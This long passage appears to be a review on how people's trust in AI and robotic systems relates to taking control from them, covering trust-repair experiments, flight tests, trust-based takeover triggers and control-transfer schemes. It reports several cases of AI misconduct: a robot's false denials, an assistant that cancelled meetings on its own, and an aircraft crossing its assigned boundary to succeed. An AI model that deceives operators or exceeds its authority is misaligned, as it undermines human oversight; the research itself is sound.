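Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested whether a robot's messages could repair trust after it made errors. They recruited 400 people online to check the boxes that a warehouse robot picked in a simulation. For 80 of them, the robot made no errors. For the rest, it picked the wrong box three times out of ten, and after each error it apologised, denied the error, promised to do better, or remained silent. How well apologies and denials worked depended on how much each participant saw the robot as having a mind, such as a capacity for emotion or intention. The same apology may therefore reassure one operator but not another.

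Denials and promises are risky for a machine because they can prove false. In this experiment, the robot's denial was false, and participants could see this by comparing the serial number on the box with the one on their screen. The robot also promised to get the next box right, but it made another error after two boxes.

*WSM-Aware HRI* describes the wider evidence.

A 2026 paper on robot failures cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame restored more trust than denials, and a denial sometimes did worse than silence. It also reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. In Bai and Chen's study, by contrast, the robot regained the most trust by blaming outside factors. The results may differ because of whether people could check the excuse, since a denial they can see is false gives them a second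 reason for distrust.

Attempts to repair trust also become less effective with repetition. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises another 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. The "three strikes" label for this result shouldn't become a rule for withdrawing equipment, because a robot that makes three errors in 10,000 decisions might be excellent, while one that makes three in ten boxes is poor. But it is healthy that repairs lose their effect, since an operator who has heard the same apology three times has good evidence that it does not predict improvement.

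The timing of a repair also matters. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which more people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency if it tried to repair trust during the emergency than if it had tried earlier, after its mistake. A message may work best when a person has to decide whether to rely on the machine, but that is also when she has the least time to check whether the message is true.

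### Trust over a long working relationship

Most of these experiments followed people for minutes or hours, but a pilot might work with the same type of aircraft for years. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020), Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed an account of how trust develops over such periods. Their central idea is relationship equity, a store of goodwill between teammates that good interactions add to and bad ones use up. A teammate with plenty of goodwill in store can make a mistake without losing much trust, while one with little may lose trust over something minor. (The beta model also predicts that a long good record will soften the effect of a failure.)

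On this account, trust repair should make trust accurate, like the trust calibration cues described earlier, and this sometimes means lowering it. An aircraft might apologise after an error if the pilot trusts it too little, or give a warning before a task it does badly if the pilot trusts it too much. De Visser and colleagues also recommend work agreements, which set explicit rules for how the human and the robot will work together.

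Relationship equity plausibly describes how people feel, but it is a doubtful reason to rely on a machine. A human wingman who has flown well for two years is still the same person after a bad night. An uncrewed aircraft, however, may receive new software overnight and keep its name and reputation, so goodwill towards the old version could lead people to check the new one less closely than they should.

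### Repairing trust without repairing the machine

The main objection to trust repair is that an apology can raise trust without making the machine more reliable. Suppose an AI system has identified vehicles correctly 90% of the time, and its operator expects that accuracy. After a bad error she expects only 60%, and an apology raises her estimate to 80%. Whether the apology has helped depends on what caused the error.

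| Cause of the error | Actual accuracy now | Her estimate before the apology (60%) | Her estimate after the apology (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the system's ordinary errors | 90% | 30 points too low | 10 points too low |
| A damaged sensor | 50% | 10 points too high | 30 points too high |

If the error was ordinary, the apology corrects her overreaction. If the sensor is damaged, she already trusts the system too much, and the apology makes this worse. It may also make her less likely to report the fault to someone who could fix it.

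Supporters of trust repair can reply that overreactions are common, and that a unit that stops using a good system after every ordinary error will lose most of its benefit. Kox and colleagues accept that maximising trust is not a goal in itself, and recommend repair for undertrust. This is a good reply when somebody knows that the system still works as well as before. But an apology cannot establish that, so trust repair should wait for evidence that technicians have fixed the fault, or that the error was within the system's known error rate. Until then, the system should report what failed and which functions the failure affects.

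Uneventful use provides this evidence slowly. A system that still fails 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 29 cases in a row right. An operator must therefore see 29 successes and no failures to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more. Yet in the house search, participants' trust rose after a single piece of advice whose outcome they did not know.

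Direct tests can be much quicker. Technicians could replace the drone's camera and then test it on a large set of scenes with known answers, including the one it got wrong. The operator could use the results to help judge the drone's reliability, and good results could be one condition for giving control back to it.

### From online tasks to combat

Kox and colleagues ran their experiment online because pandemic restrictions prevented them from using virtual-reality headsets in a laboratory, and they suspect that headsets would have produced stronger feelings of trust and betrayal. Participants watched someone else's search and could not slow down, check a room or switch off the drone, so the experiment measured their opinion of the drone and not their reliance on it. Esterwood and Robert's participants risked nothing more than points and the chance of a $5 bonus. The drone-team experiments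 had much longer sessions, of about seven hours, but their participants were mostly young adults from a university community, and a person in another room played the AI pilot.

Soldiers probably lose trust in a machine when they see it fail and regain some of it if nothing else goes wrong, since the military participants in the house search did both. These changes could be much larger or smaller in combat. If a drone marks a house as clear and a soldier's friend is then killed inside, the soldier may never trust that drone again, however well technicians repair it. He may also have to use it the next morning because his unit has nothing else. No experimenter could stage such an event, so the evidence would have to come from records of real operations that cover both the soldier's trust and the drone's later performance.

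## When do operators take control on their own initiative?

People sometimes lose trust in a machine without taking control from it, as when a soldier has to use a drone he no longer trusts. They also sometimes take over from machines they trust as much as ever. Psychologists began studying the connection between trust and takeover around 1990, using a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. Operators could switch between automatic and manual control whenever they liked, so the experimenters could see what made them choose each.

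### The pasteurizer experiments

In the simulated plant, a pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurized. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is discarded. The operator adjusts the heating by hand, but can either type in a pump speed or let an automatic mode match it to the incoming flow.

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray gave the pump various faults. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it more closely the less they trusted it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so an operator might well take over from a pump whose fault made no difference to the plant. Distrust spread from one function of a component to another, but not to independent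 components. These operators were therefore more discriminating than Shaw's students, whose opinion of three good drones fell because of one bad one.

A doctoral thesis from the University of Tsukuba, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), repeated the experiment with a rebuilt version of the plant. Some faults made the pump run 10% faster than requested or vary at random. Others made the screen show the wrong speed, whether or not the pump was working properly.

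Muir and Moray found a strong correlation between trust and use of the automation. In the replication, the correlation was only 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much participants used the automatic mode. The replication is also weak evidence about takeovers, because it pools repeated ratings from only nine men. Three of them always ran the pump by hand and three always left it on automatic, so six of the nine never switched between modes.

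The participants in the replication used the automatic mode 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that these participants found manual control difficult and lacked confidence in their ability to do it. In interviews, participants said they had expected the automatic mode to get them better scores, which fits the second explanation. (The replication also contradicted Muir and Moray's finding that faith matters most at first. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, report that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. In the thesis, the best predictor was dependability.)

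### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee measured operators' confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the machine. His doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), describes four experiments with a pasteurizer that had three automatic controllers. He and Moray published a journal article with the same title in 1994.

In the first experiment, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. In the second, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. These figures include the biases, so they overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. In the third, the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. Roughly, people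 tend to leave a machine in control when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to take over when they trust themselves more.

Suppose two pilots are each directing a YFQ-44A in a search for a mobile radar, and both think the aircraft has a 70% chance of finding it. The first pilot thinks she would have an 85% chance if she chose the route herself, so she takes over the route. The second thinks he would have only a 50% chance, so he waits. If the aircraft then makes a mistake and he lowers his estimate to 60%, he will still wait. But after a month of practice in a simulator, he might put his own chances at 80% and take over, even if he still gives the aircraft a 70% chance.

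The first pilot may be wrong to take over even if her trust in the aircraft is well calibrated. If the aircraft really has a 70% chance of success and she has only a 60% chance, her takeover makes the search less likely to succeed. She has overestimated her own ability, and better information about the aircraft would not correct that.

An operator who takes control might also be slow to give it back. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), operators took manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances interfered with their manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. The effort of switching cannot explain this, because engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command.

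Not all pasteurizer studies found such persistence. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite research in which operators turned to the automation, even when it was unreliable, once they could no longer manage the plant by hand. Operators may differ in how soon they recognise that they are failing.

### Taking over one decision at a time

Operators in laboratory studies usually have to choose between automatic and manual control, but operators in real control rooms often take over a single decision and leave the rest to the machine. Balfe and colleagues watched experienced British rail signallers at four centres, where software sets the routes for trains. A signaller can switch the software off, disable it on one section of track, or set a route before it does. Signallers rarely switch it off entirely except in extreme disruption, but they often intervene briefly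 to force or prevent a particular decision.

The software does not show which route it will set next, so rail signallers have to judge from experience when to step in. Just before stepping in, they often sat up, watched one part of the screen and kept a hand on the trackerball. How much signallers intervened was related to some aspects of their trust, and understanding of the software emerged as the most important aspect. Balfe and colleagues suggest that reliability matters less here than in laboratory studies because signalling software has to be highly reliable. The evidence is civilian, but it comes from experts using a system that had been in service for decades.

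An F-22 pilot could do much the same by sending the YFQ-44A a new directive just before she expects it to make a bad turn. A flight log might record this as ordinary direction, although she intervened because she did not trust the aircraft to decide correctly.

### IMPACTS and the moving threshold

Ming Hou of Defence Research and Development Canada, the Canadian military's research agency, helped develop a trust model called IMPACTS. The model, described in *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021), lists seven qualities that an autonomous system needs for people to trust it: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. Intention, for example, means that the system understands and supports what its human partner is trying to achieve. Hou and colleagues used the list to design a decision aid for attacking targets, and experts who tried it in a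 large exercise with several uncrewed vehicles responded favourably.

A list of desirable qualities helps designers but does not by itself predict when someone will take control. A later version, IMPACTS homeostasis, is more useful for this. In biology, homeostasis is the way a body keeps its temperature and other conditions within limits. *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) applies the idea to a system that continually evaluates and adjusts the trust between a person and an AI system.

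In the homeostasis model, operators take control when their trust in the machine is below a threshold. Both trust and the threshold can change during a mission. In the following hypothetical flight with a YFQ-44A, both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Trust | Threshold | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine transit | 0.7 | 0.4 | Leaves the aircraft in control |
| The same transit after a navigation error | 0.5 | 0.4 | Leaves the aircraft in control |
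| Flying close to a crewed tanker, with no error | 0.7 | 0.8 | Takes over |

The error in the second row lowers the pilot's trust, but there is little for the aircraft to hit, so she leaves it in control. In the third row she takes over even though the aircraft has made no error. She trusts it as much as she did during the transit, but a collision with the tanker could kill the tanker's crew, so she would need to trust it more to leave it in control.

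*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a similar approach called trust satisficing, from the economists' term for settling for what is good enough. In this approach, the amount of trust a team needs depends on the context, even during normal operation.

### The Canadian flight tests

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied the threshold model to about 200 hours of tests between 2021 and 2023. Software from the Canadian company Ribbit allowed a small two-seat aeroplane to taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could disengage the software and fly by hand. When the aircraft flew without a safety pilot, a remote pilot could take control from the ground.

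The threshold was lowest on the ground, where the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during takeoff as the aircraft gathered speed and the crew had more to monitor, including the remaining runway and the engine. Pilots held a hand over the disengage switch, as the signallers kept a hand on the trackerball. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, they became stressed and distrustful even when the movement was safe. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. It rose again on the approach, faster than during takeoff, and peaked during landing.

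In cruise, the software always gave a smoother ride and held course more precisely than the test pilot, and trust in it slowly rose. Some flights required deliberate oscillations to measure how the aircraft responded. Pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control.

The one takeover that Wang and colleagues chart happened during taxiing, the phase with the least risk. The pilot's trust was stable, but the pilot became impatient because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human would. The engineers thought the software was taxiing as it should.

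This is a real example of a takeover without a loss of trust, but it exposes a weakness in the model. Wang and colleagues treat the pilot's impatience as a rise in the trust threshold. If anything that makes a pilot take over counts as such a rise, the model can explain every takeover afterwards without having predicted any of them. A simpler explanation is that the pilot trusted the software to taxi safely but wanted to get there sooner.

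The evidence has other limits. Two pilots and three engineers reconstructed their trust and thresholds after the tests, from cockpit videos and flight data. They inferred their trust from disengagements and cautious body language, so it is unsurprising that the curves agree with what the pilots did. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, and another, Hou, had helped to devise the model. The authors acknowledge that such models cannot yet predict trust numerically, and recommend controlled tests with repeatable manoeuvres.

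### The X-62A air combat tests

The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. In 2023, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI software flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off and take control, but DARPA announced in 2024 that the pilots had not needed to during the dogfights.

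Under the threshold model, the pilots did not take over because their trust stayed above the threshold throughout. They might have trusted the AI a great deal, or the limits set for the test might have made moderate trust sufficient. They also had a reason to leave the AI in control that a pilot in combat would not have, since the flights were meant to test how it flew. The absence of takeovers therefore cannot show how much they trusted it. In the Canadian tests, by contrast, one pilot took over control of a slow aircraft on a taxiway, while these pilots left an AI in control of a fighter in a dogfight. The danger of a situation is a poor guide to whether a pilot will take over unless one also knows what the pilot is trying to achieve.

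### Hard tasks and a second job

A small civilian experiment measured both trust and takeovers as they happened. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. Meanwhile, the students had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. Each time, the robot either tried to collect the object or asked for help. If it tried, the student could let it continue or take over with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 96% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked its direct path.

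Students rated their trust after every attempt. The researchers then fitted an equation for the chance that a student would leave the robot in control:

chance of relying = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

For easy attempts, x = 0.09 × trust + 0.08 × engagement + 3.6. For hard ones, x = 0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7. Engagement is the student's involvement in the ball task, estimated on a scale of 0 to 10 from how well they did it. The table shows the chance of a takeover these equations give.

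| Trust | Engagement in the ball task | Takeover on an easy attempt | Takeover on a hard attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.0% | 21% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.0% | 33% |

At a trust level of 7, a student is about 17 times as likely to take over on a hard attempt as on an easy one. A three-point fall in trust has a much smaller effect. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which most participants were also more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks.

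The students rated the robot as a whole, and may well have trusted it less with a blocked path than with a clear one. The experiment cannot rule this out. If they did, their trust would show good functional specificity, in Lee and See's terms, and the takeovers would reflect lower trust in the robot at that particular task. But even then, the robot need not have done anything to lose a student's trust, since moving from an easy object to a hard one would be enough.

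The last row of the table helps to explain why workload can affect takeovers in opposite ways. During the Canadian takeoffs, the extra work consisted of watching the aircraft itself, and pilots became readier to take over. The students' extra work was elsewhere, and the more absorbed they were in it, the more they left the robot alone. An earlier version of the experiment without the ball task had an interruption rate of 17.3%, compared with 9.5% with it. (Engagement may partly reflect trust, however, since people who distrust a robot watch it more and do worse at their other task.)

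Many of the takeovers were probably unnecessary. The experiment awarded three points when the robot succeeded alone, deducted four when it failed, and awarded none when a student took over. Since the robot succeeded in 75% of hard attempts, leaving it alone was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Taking over therefore lowered the expected score unless the student could see that the robot was about to fail.

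A robot that expects an interruption can do better by asking for help, which earned one point. A hard attempt is expected to earn 1.25 points if the student doesn't interrupt, but less than one point once the chance of a takeover exceeds 20%. Above that threshold, asking is expected to earn more, ignoring the ball task and any later effects. Asking is also better for trust. If trust starts at 7, the fitted model predicts 6.96 after the robot asks for help on a hard attempt and 6.32 after the student takes over unasked.

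Mangalindan and Srivastava programmed the robot to ask for help on hard attempts when it estimated that the student's trust or engagement was low. In a test with five new participants, the median score was 65.75, compared with 57 when the robot always tried by itself. Participants took control 16 times instead of 23, although some of that drop was inevitable because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts they can interrupt.

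## Should a fall in trust trigger a takeover?

Mangalindan and Srivastava's robot asked for help with hard objects when it estimated that a student's trust or engagement was low. Designers could go further and have software return control to the human whenever her estimated trust falls below a set level. If she can already take over at any time, this trigger makes a difference only when her trust falls and she does not take over, perhaps because she is busy or has orders to leave the machine alone.

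### The case for a trust trigger

Operators may notice things that a machine's sensors miss. Suppose the F-22 pilot hears over the radio that another unit's YFQ-44A has just flown towards a tanker, hours after a software update that her own aircraft also received. Nothing in her aircraft's data shows a fault, but her trust in it falls, and for a good reason. Software that could detect this fall would be responding to a warning that no sensor had recorded. (Between trust reports, the beta model would miss it.)

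An AI system that its operator distrusts is also of little use. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) note in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* that people lose the benefits of automation when they override it out of distrust. A pilot who checks every turn an autonomous aircraft makes may spend more effort than she would planning the route herself. This is a good reason to give the aircraft a different job on the next mission, but a weaker reason for the pilot to take over during this one, since she may have delegated the job because she had no attention to spare.

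A University of Michigan project on semi-autonomous military vehicles, which included US Army engineers, started from the principle that people should become less willing to give a machine control when it fails to meet their expectations. That is sensible if the expectations were reasonable, but a driver who expected too much of a vehicle can be disappointed by it even when it drives better than he does.

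Another argument for takeover is that a commander answers for what her AI systems do, and it seems unfair to hold her responsible for one she no longer trusts. But she would also answer for the result if she took over and did worse.

### When trust and performance disagree

A trust trigger has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong, depending on whether the operator's trust is high or low and whether the AI is working properly.

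| | AI working properly | AI failing |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | No takeover, correctly | No takeover, although the AI is failing (overtrust) |
| Low trust | Needless takeover (undertrust) | Takeover, probably correctly |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado belongs in the top right, and a ground controller who distrusts a sound drone belongs in the bottom left. The trigger depends on the operator's judgement, so it is right only when her trust is well calibrated. If her trust were always well calibrated, she would usually know when to take over without the trigger. It would mainly help someone who judges the machine correctly but fails to act.

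Even in the bottom right, a takeover helps only if the human can do better than the failing AI. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, by Williams, Yuh and Jain, therefore considers self-confidence as well as trust, as Lee and Moray did. For example, a pilot may have lost trust in the aircraft's route planning but trust her own even less, because jamming keeps her from seeing where the enemy's radars are. It would then be better to send the aircraft to circle at a safe point than to give her the task.

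Trust may also change too slowly. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues propose in *Human Autonomy Teaming* that trust responds to change with a delay, as some materials do (hysteresis). If they are right, a trust trigger could fire well after the AI has begun to fail, and then leave the human in control long after someone has fixed the AI. Estimating trust adds a further delay. OPTIMo's estimate would need 69 seconds of continuous failure to fall from 0.7 to below 0.5, using the constants that Xu fitted for one participant and no correction for the person's behaviour.

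An enemy who knew about the trigger could provoke distrust deliberately. He would only have to make the aircraft look unreliable, for example by transmitting false radar signals so that it kept turning away from threats that weren't there. The trigger would then give the pilot an extra job at a time the enemy chose. If she were directing four aircraft and her distrust spread from one to the others, as it did among Shaw's students, she could receive four extra jobs at once. An enemy who had taken control of the aircraft would instead send her reassuring reports to keep her trust. Most teams in McNeese and colleagues' experiment missed a hijacking of this kind.

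### The false-alarm problem

Suppose an AI system fails in 50 of 1,000 task segments, and a trust trigger catches 80% of the failures (40) but also fires in 10% of the 950 segments without a failure (95). The trigger then causes 135 takeovers, of which only 40 (30%) respond to a real failure, and it misses the other ten failures.

The same trigger does worse with a better machine, as the table shows.

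| Failures in 1,000 segments | Failures caught | Needless takeovers | Share of takeovers that respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

As the machine improves, it fails less often, but the trigger can still misfire on about as many sound segments. A unit could find the trigger useful with an early version of an aircraft, then find it nearly always wrong after two years of improvements. With 50 failures, the misfire rate would have to drop from 10% to about 4% for half the takeovers to be right.

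A 30% success rate could still be acceptable. The trigger is worth using if the 40 failures it catches would have done more harm than the 95 needless takeovers, so a failure must do, on average, at least 2.4 times as much harm as a needless takeover. The trigger easily meets that threshold if a failure means a lost aircraft and a needless takeover means 20 seconds of a pilot's attention. But that threshold applies only if the human corrects every failure the trigger catches. If she corrects only half, it doubles to about 4.8.

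A pilot's trust threshold rises with risk, so a takeover trigger tied to that threshold would probably cause the most needless takeovers during attacks and close formation flying, when she has the least time for an extra task.

### Triggers that do not depend on trust

Software can respond to the machine, its surroundings or the operator's condition instead of her opinion.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
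|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A friendly aircraft enters the firing area | Somebody has to list the event in advance |
| Measured performance | The aircraft is 500 metres off its route for ten seconds | The result of some tasks, such as a strike, may not be known for hours |
| Departure from tested conditions | The smoke is thicker than in any test | The AI may cope well in unfamiliar conditions |
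| The AI's own uncertainty | Confidence in an identification falls below 80% | The AI may be confident and wrong |
| Operator state | The pilot has stopped responding | It is often a reason to keep control away from her |
| Run-time safety monitor | The predicted path will hit the ground | It covers only rules that engineers can state exactly |
| Breach of authority | The aircraft crosses its assigned boundary | The limits must be explicit, and the AI must be unable to change the monitor |

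Software can use measured performance to copy some of an operator's useful interventions without estimating how much the operator trusts the robot. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), an operator could steer a robot with a joypad or click on a place and let the robot drive there. Only the operator could switch between these modes in one version, while in another the software could also switch, based on an error in the robot's motion. The researchers set the software's parameters using the switches that operators had made to improve performance in earlier experiments.

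*Analysis and Synthesis of Effective Human-Robot Interaction at Varying Levels* (Spencer, 2015) combines the robot's performance with the human's workload. This addresses a weakness of using performance alone, since a robot that is doing slightly badly may still be a better choice than an operator who is already overloaded.

Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, proposed that a robot adjust how independently it acts based on a measure of its own confidence. Their results were preliminary. Such a robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake, which a performance trigger cannot do. But the human may be no more certain than the robot, and the robot's confidence may be misplaced. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that AI agents can express confidence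 and warmth without having shown competence. They suggest tying statements of confidence to evidence from the task and the agent's record.

A run-time safety monitor checks a system's behaviour against fixed rules while it operates. Wang's (2017) presentation *Trust-based Control and Motion Planning* lists two such methods for switching between manual and autonomous planning. One is Simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, thoroughly tested one. The advanced controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to the simple controller before the system enters a state from which the simple controller could not recover. Because no human has to react, this design is attractive for failures that take a second or less. It cannot help with a mistake that breaks no rule, such as flying safely to the wrong place.

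A breach of authority needs its own takeover trigger because an AI system can exceed its limits while performing well. For example, a commander might send a YFQ-44A to find a radar within a set area, and the aircraft might find the radar by crossing the boundary.

If a system breaks a limit but gets good results, a commander who sees only the results would have no reason to trust it less, and a performance monitor might record a success. The limit therefore has to be one that separate software can check, such as a boundary on a map or a list of permitted targets.

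### Trust-based feedback control

An estimate of trust can be useful without changing who is in control. Akash and colleagues used one to decide how much information to show an operator.

In each mission of their online experiment, participants searched 15 simulated buildings for gunmen, with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Searching a building took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. The robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended a type of armour. At medium transparency it added a sensor reading, and at high transparency it also showed seven thermal images that participants could judge for themselves.

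The researchers modelled trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low. Their software inferred trust from whether a person followed the recommendation, and workload from how long she took to decide. It then chose the level of transparency that it expected to give the best mix of correct decisions and quick ones. (The method, a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, is a standard way of choosing actions when some of what matters is invisible.)

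Using data from 196 people, the researchers estimated an 87% chance that a person began with high trust, although nobody had told participants how often the robot failed. When the researchers gave correct decisions much more weight than speed, the software showed the thermal images if there was a very high probability that a person's trust was high. It therefore prompted people to look more closely when they were most likely to be trusting the robot too much, which a trigger based on falling trust would never do.

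In tests with another 197 people, the adaptive versions performed between the fixed high and low levels of transparency. People made the best decisions when they were always shown the images, but they took longer. Adaptive control therefore let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it did not beat the fixed levels on both. Akash and colleagues left the study of systems that act on their own to future work.

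In their model, "trust" also comes close to meaning compliance. A person with high trust follows the recommendation 98% of the time, and a person with low trust almost always rejects it. But people can have other reasons to reject advice. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance that gunmen are inside, so light armour takes 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. The advice to wear light armour is worth following only if it is right at least 80% of the time. A participant who saw only the recommendation would therefore save time by rejecting it, even if she knew exactly how accurate the robot was. The software would wrongly count her rejection as low trust, and so would a takeover trigger that used the same estimate.

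### Trust-based robot control

In *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, Saeidi and Wang (2015) use trust to choose between manual and autonomous control. Like John Lee's model of pasteurizer operators, their scheme weighs trust against self-confidence. However, it is based on what they call "objective and unbiased measures" of the human and robot working together, not on how much the operator says she trusts the robot.

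Wang explained this choice in a 2017 presentation. People who trust a robot too much or too little give it the wrong amount of autonomy, which lowers performance and adds to their own workload. Wang equates "objective trust" with trustworthiness. If the F-22 pilot stopped trusting an aircraft that was working properly, a controller that followed objective trust would leave the aircraft in control, because its trigger would be the aircraft's performance rather than the pilot's trust.

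Saeidi and Wang also designed an algorithm to help people gradually adopt a better switching pattern. They showed that it worked in simulation, but did not test it outside simulation.

A later scheme does the opposite, offering the human control of planning when trust is high. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, simulated a team of scouting robots that normally planned cautious routes around obstacles. Once estimated trust in a robot was high enough, the robot suggested that the human plan a shorter but riskier route between the obstacles. She could decline, and the researchers assumed that her decision would depend partly on whether she was busy. If she accepted, she set the waypoints and the robot still drove itself along them.

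The researchers point out that other schemes switch to manual control when trust is lost. Their own scheme makes sense because a human has to trust a robot before directing it to attempt a narrow gap. Who should be in control therefore depends not only on the level of trust but also on what the human and the robot would each do with that control.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

A trigger usually leads to a single decision that gives control to either the human or the machine. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows how badly this can work, using the example of Electric Elves, an office system at the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user for presentations.

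An early version of Friday learned from its user when to hand over a decision, then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One user's Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user had not replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

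Scerri and colleagues replaced these single transfers with planned sequences. In the strategy H(5)A, the human has control for five minutes, and if she has not answered by then, the agent decides. A sequence can also include a step that gives the human more time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. To compare strategies, the agent considers how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely the human is to answer by a given time, how much harm delay would do, and how much disruption it would cause to gain more time.

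The same calculation works for an aircraft. Suppose a YFQ-44A has to choose between two routes. The pilot's choice is worth 10 points and the aircraft's is worth 6. Waiting loses 1 point if the pilot answers within five seconds. If she doesn't, the aircraft can choose for itself, with 3 points lost to the delay, or keep waiting for her and lose 8 points in total.

| Strategy | Expected value if she answers in time with probability 0.6 | With probability 0.3 |
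|---|---|---|
| Aircraft decides at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Wait for the pilot | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wait five seconds, then decide | 6.6 | 4.8 |

The pilot makes the better choice in both columns, but asking her is worthwhile only if she has at least a 50% chance of answering in time. Her trust in the aircraft is not part of the calculation, though it could matter indirectly if distrust made her watch the aircraft more closely and answer faster.

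Electric Elves ran for more than six months and made many thousands of decisions about when to ask a user. Scerri and colleagues report that the later version decided sensibly, but a badly timed meeting does much less harm than a badly timed attack. Users wanted guarantees that Friday would leave certain decisions to them, so the team let them set constraints that the calculation could not override. A commander would need the same power, because the calculation could rely on a wrong estimate of harm.

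### Flip-Team

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) presents a rule called Flip-Team that accounts for the chance that the human will actually take over. The paper's simplest condition takes a few steps to derive.

Let C<sub>A</sub> be the expected future cost if the AI stays in control and C<sub>H</sub> the expected future cost if the human takes over. Costs here include poor performance as well as effort. An attempt to override the AI has a switching cost s, such as the effort of turning attention to it, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the AI stays in control and the human has still paid s. The expected cost of trying is therefore

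p × C<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p) × C<sub>A</sub> + s

Trying pays if this is less than C<sub>A</sub>, the cost of leaving the AI alone. Subtracting and rearranging gives

C<sub>A</sub> − C<sub>H</sub> > s / p

The left side is the human's cost advantage. With a switching cost of 2, the advantage has to exceed 2.5 if the probability of override is 0.8, and 10 if it is 0.2. The less likely an override is, the larger the advantage has to be to justify attempting it.

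Flip-Team also lets the AI request a handoff, which always succeeds but adds an extra switching cost. If that cost is 1, a requested handoff is worthwhile once the human's advantage exceeds 2 + 1 = 3. Requests make no difference with an operator who overrides 80% of the time, because her threshold is already 2.5. With one who overrides only 20% of the time, they lower the threshold from 10 to 3. The ability to request a handoff is therefore most valuable when the operator is unlikely to step in, which may be because she trusts the AI too much.

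The model does not represent trust directly. Banik and Hovakimyan say that trust, mental load and the importance of the task all influence the probability of override, and they leave checking this against real operators to future work. If a pilot's falling trust raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, a smaller advantage over the aircraft is enough to justify a takeover. But if she would do no better than the aircraft, a takeover is not justified at any probability.

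The evidence for Flip-Team comes from a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone, that moved only up and down. It had to descend to a target height under the control of a simulated human or a simulated AI. Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team's average cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than when the human always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the AI always did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results.

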